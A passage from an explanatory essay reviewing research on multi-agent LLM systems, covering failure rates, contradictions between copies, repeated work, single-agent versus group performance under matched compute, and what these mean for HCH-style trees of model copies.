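Wrong assumptions are a common cause of failure in groups of models, even though copies of one model share the same training and so should fill many gaps in a question the same way. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the failures in 1,642 records of models working together. In 6.8% of the labelled failures, a model went ahead on a wrong assumption when it should have asked for clarification. Another 2.8% involved lost context, and in 0.85% a model held back information that another needed.

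These figures probably understate the problem of lost context, because a reader of the record can see a model make a bad guess but may not notice a fact that nobody mentioned. The systems assigned roles, such as programmer and tester, and used older models, so their failure rates may not apply to a tree of identical copies. But the models sometimes failed to ask each other questions even though they could, and strong HCH would face the same difficulty.

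Kim and colleagues looked for contradictions by comparing what different copies wrote. In the systems they studied, the median share of text that contradicted another copy's was 2.3% in successful runs and 8.1% in failed runs. This doesn't show that the contradictions caused the failures, since a harder problem could produce both.

Letting copies read each other's answers would expose some contradictions, but it could also lead them to settle on a wrong answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed attempts in which models discussed a problem over several rounds. Many of the failures began after the models first saw each other's answers. Sometimes the models agreed too early, dropped a correct minority answer or kept a mistaken way of framing the problem. Most of the trouble came from failing to correct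 mistakes or choose well between answers, rather than from mistakes in the first round. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers and checking evidence before the group decides.

In a tree, copies in separate branches can't influence each other in this way. The copy that reconciles their answers could still make the same mistakes, for example by accepting an assumption because most branches happened to share it. In the Hanoi experiment, attaching the same strategy to every request prevented many conflicts. This was easy because the researchers knew which strategy the copies would need.

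### Missing memory

Needless repetition of steps accounted for 15.7% of the failures in the records that Cemri and colleagues studied, a larger share than lost context. These systems kept more of a history than a tree of fresh copies would, so keeping a record is not enough to prevent repetition.

Kim and colleagues describe repeated work in a game in which players make objects from materials. A model working alone made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and making the wall. A team split the job among three copies of the model, with one handling the recipe, another the list of materials and a third the making. But looking up the recipe took no time and every copy could already see the materials, so the first two copies added only messages.

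Zhang and colleagues gave their trees some memory by storing the copies' answers in the programming environment, where the root could use them later. They also found that examples of well-split tasks worked like a manual when included in the root's instructions. With these examples, the root made better first splits and scored higher on sorting the list, even if the examples came from an unrelated task. The first split affected the final result, although the root often recovered from a bad one.

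Training can preserve such habits without taking up room in the instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model directing a tree. Its scores on their four tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it finished more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. The records came from other kinds of task, so the model had learned something general about how to direct a tree. But it learned from a stronger model, whereas in iterated amplification a model learns from its own team, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tree could keep improving by learning from itself.

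### One copy with the same computation

A tree usually does more computation than a single copy of the model, so a better answer may come from the extra computation rather than from splitting the task. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and groups of models the same number of tokens for thinking. They tested three families of models on questions that require combining several facts, and a single model did as well as the groups or better.

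Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from Shannon's information theory. A message written using only a certain text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. A copy that reads the whole text therefore starts with at least as much information as one that reads only reports about it. This argument assumes that the lone copy uses what it reads perfectly. As Tran and Kiela predicted, groups became more competitive when a lone model used a text poorly, much as they do in Anchan and Sen's model.

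Kim and colleagues made a broader comparison across six kinds of task and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The system closest to a tree had one coordinating copy and several others working under it. Its average success rates were:

| Task | One copy | Coordinator and helpers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
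| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Making objects in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions are easy to divide, because one copy can read a company's filings while another follows the news about it. In the game, each step depends on the one before, and splitting the work hurt performance. Kim and colleagues also tested groups without a coordinator. On average, across every arrangement and task, the groups did 0.3% worse than a single copy.

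This comparison may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report that the coordinated systems took almost four times as many turns as a single copy, and describe this as a larger token budget. The extra work may have contributed to the gain on financial questions. It makes the losses on other tasks more striking, because the groups did worse even though they may have had more computation.

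The comparison is also incomplete for Zhang and colleagues' trees. On the task of finding pairs, the three-level tree cost an average of $0.39 a question, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone, and GPT-5 was not tested with the extra $0.23 spent on more thinking. On the 1,000-document task, by contrast, the one-level tree cost an average of $0.99, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would have cost for GPT-5 mini to read every document once. The root saved money by using programs to choose which documents to read.

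Adding copies also adds messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that a group of six would need about 69 turns and a group of ten about 157, compared with seven for one copy. Their estimate averages over very different arrangements, from copies that never exchanged messages to copies that all wrote to one another, so a tree might need more turns or fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building software each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. In weak HCH, where each copy receives one question and sends back one answer, the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

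### What stronger models change

Kim and colleagues found that adding copies tended not to help once a single copy succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was among their best-supported results, though on the office tasks, where a single copy succeeded 62.9% of the time, one arrangement without a coordinator did slightly better than a single copy. As models improve, a single copy will pass this threshold on more tasks. The finding doesn't show how well a tree would do on tasks that no single copy can manage, which are the kind Christiano had in mind.

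A stronger model may also direct a tree better. With GPT-5 at the root, the score on finding pairs rose with each extra level. With Qwen3-Coder, another large model, the score on sorting the list fell from 48.0 with one level of copies to 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues blamed mistakes in the programs Qwen3-Coder wrote, because every copy that could call further copies had another chance to make one. Strength seems to matter more for deciding which questions to ask than for answering a small, clear question. In the Hanoi experiment, where the researchers had already divided the work, small models made about as few mistakes per move as more advanced ones.
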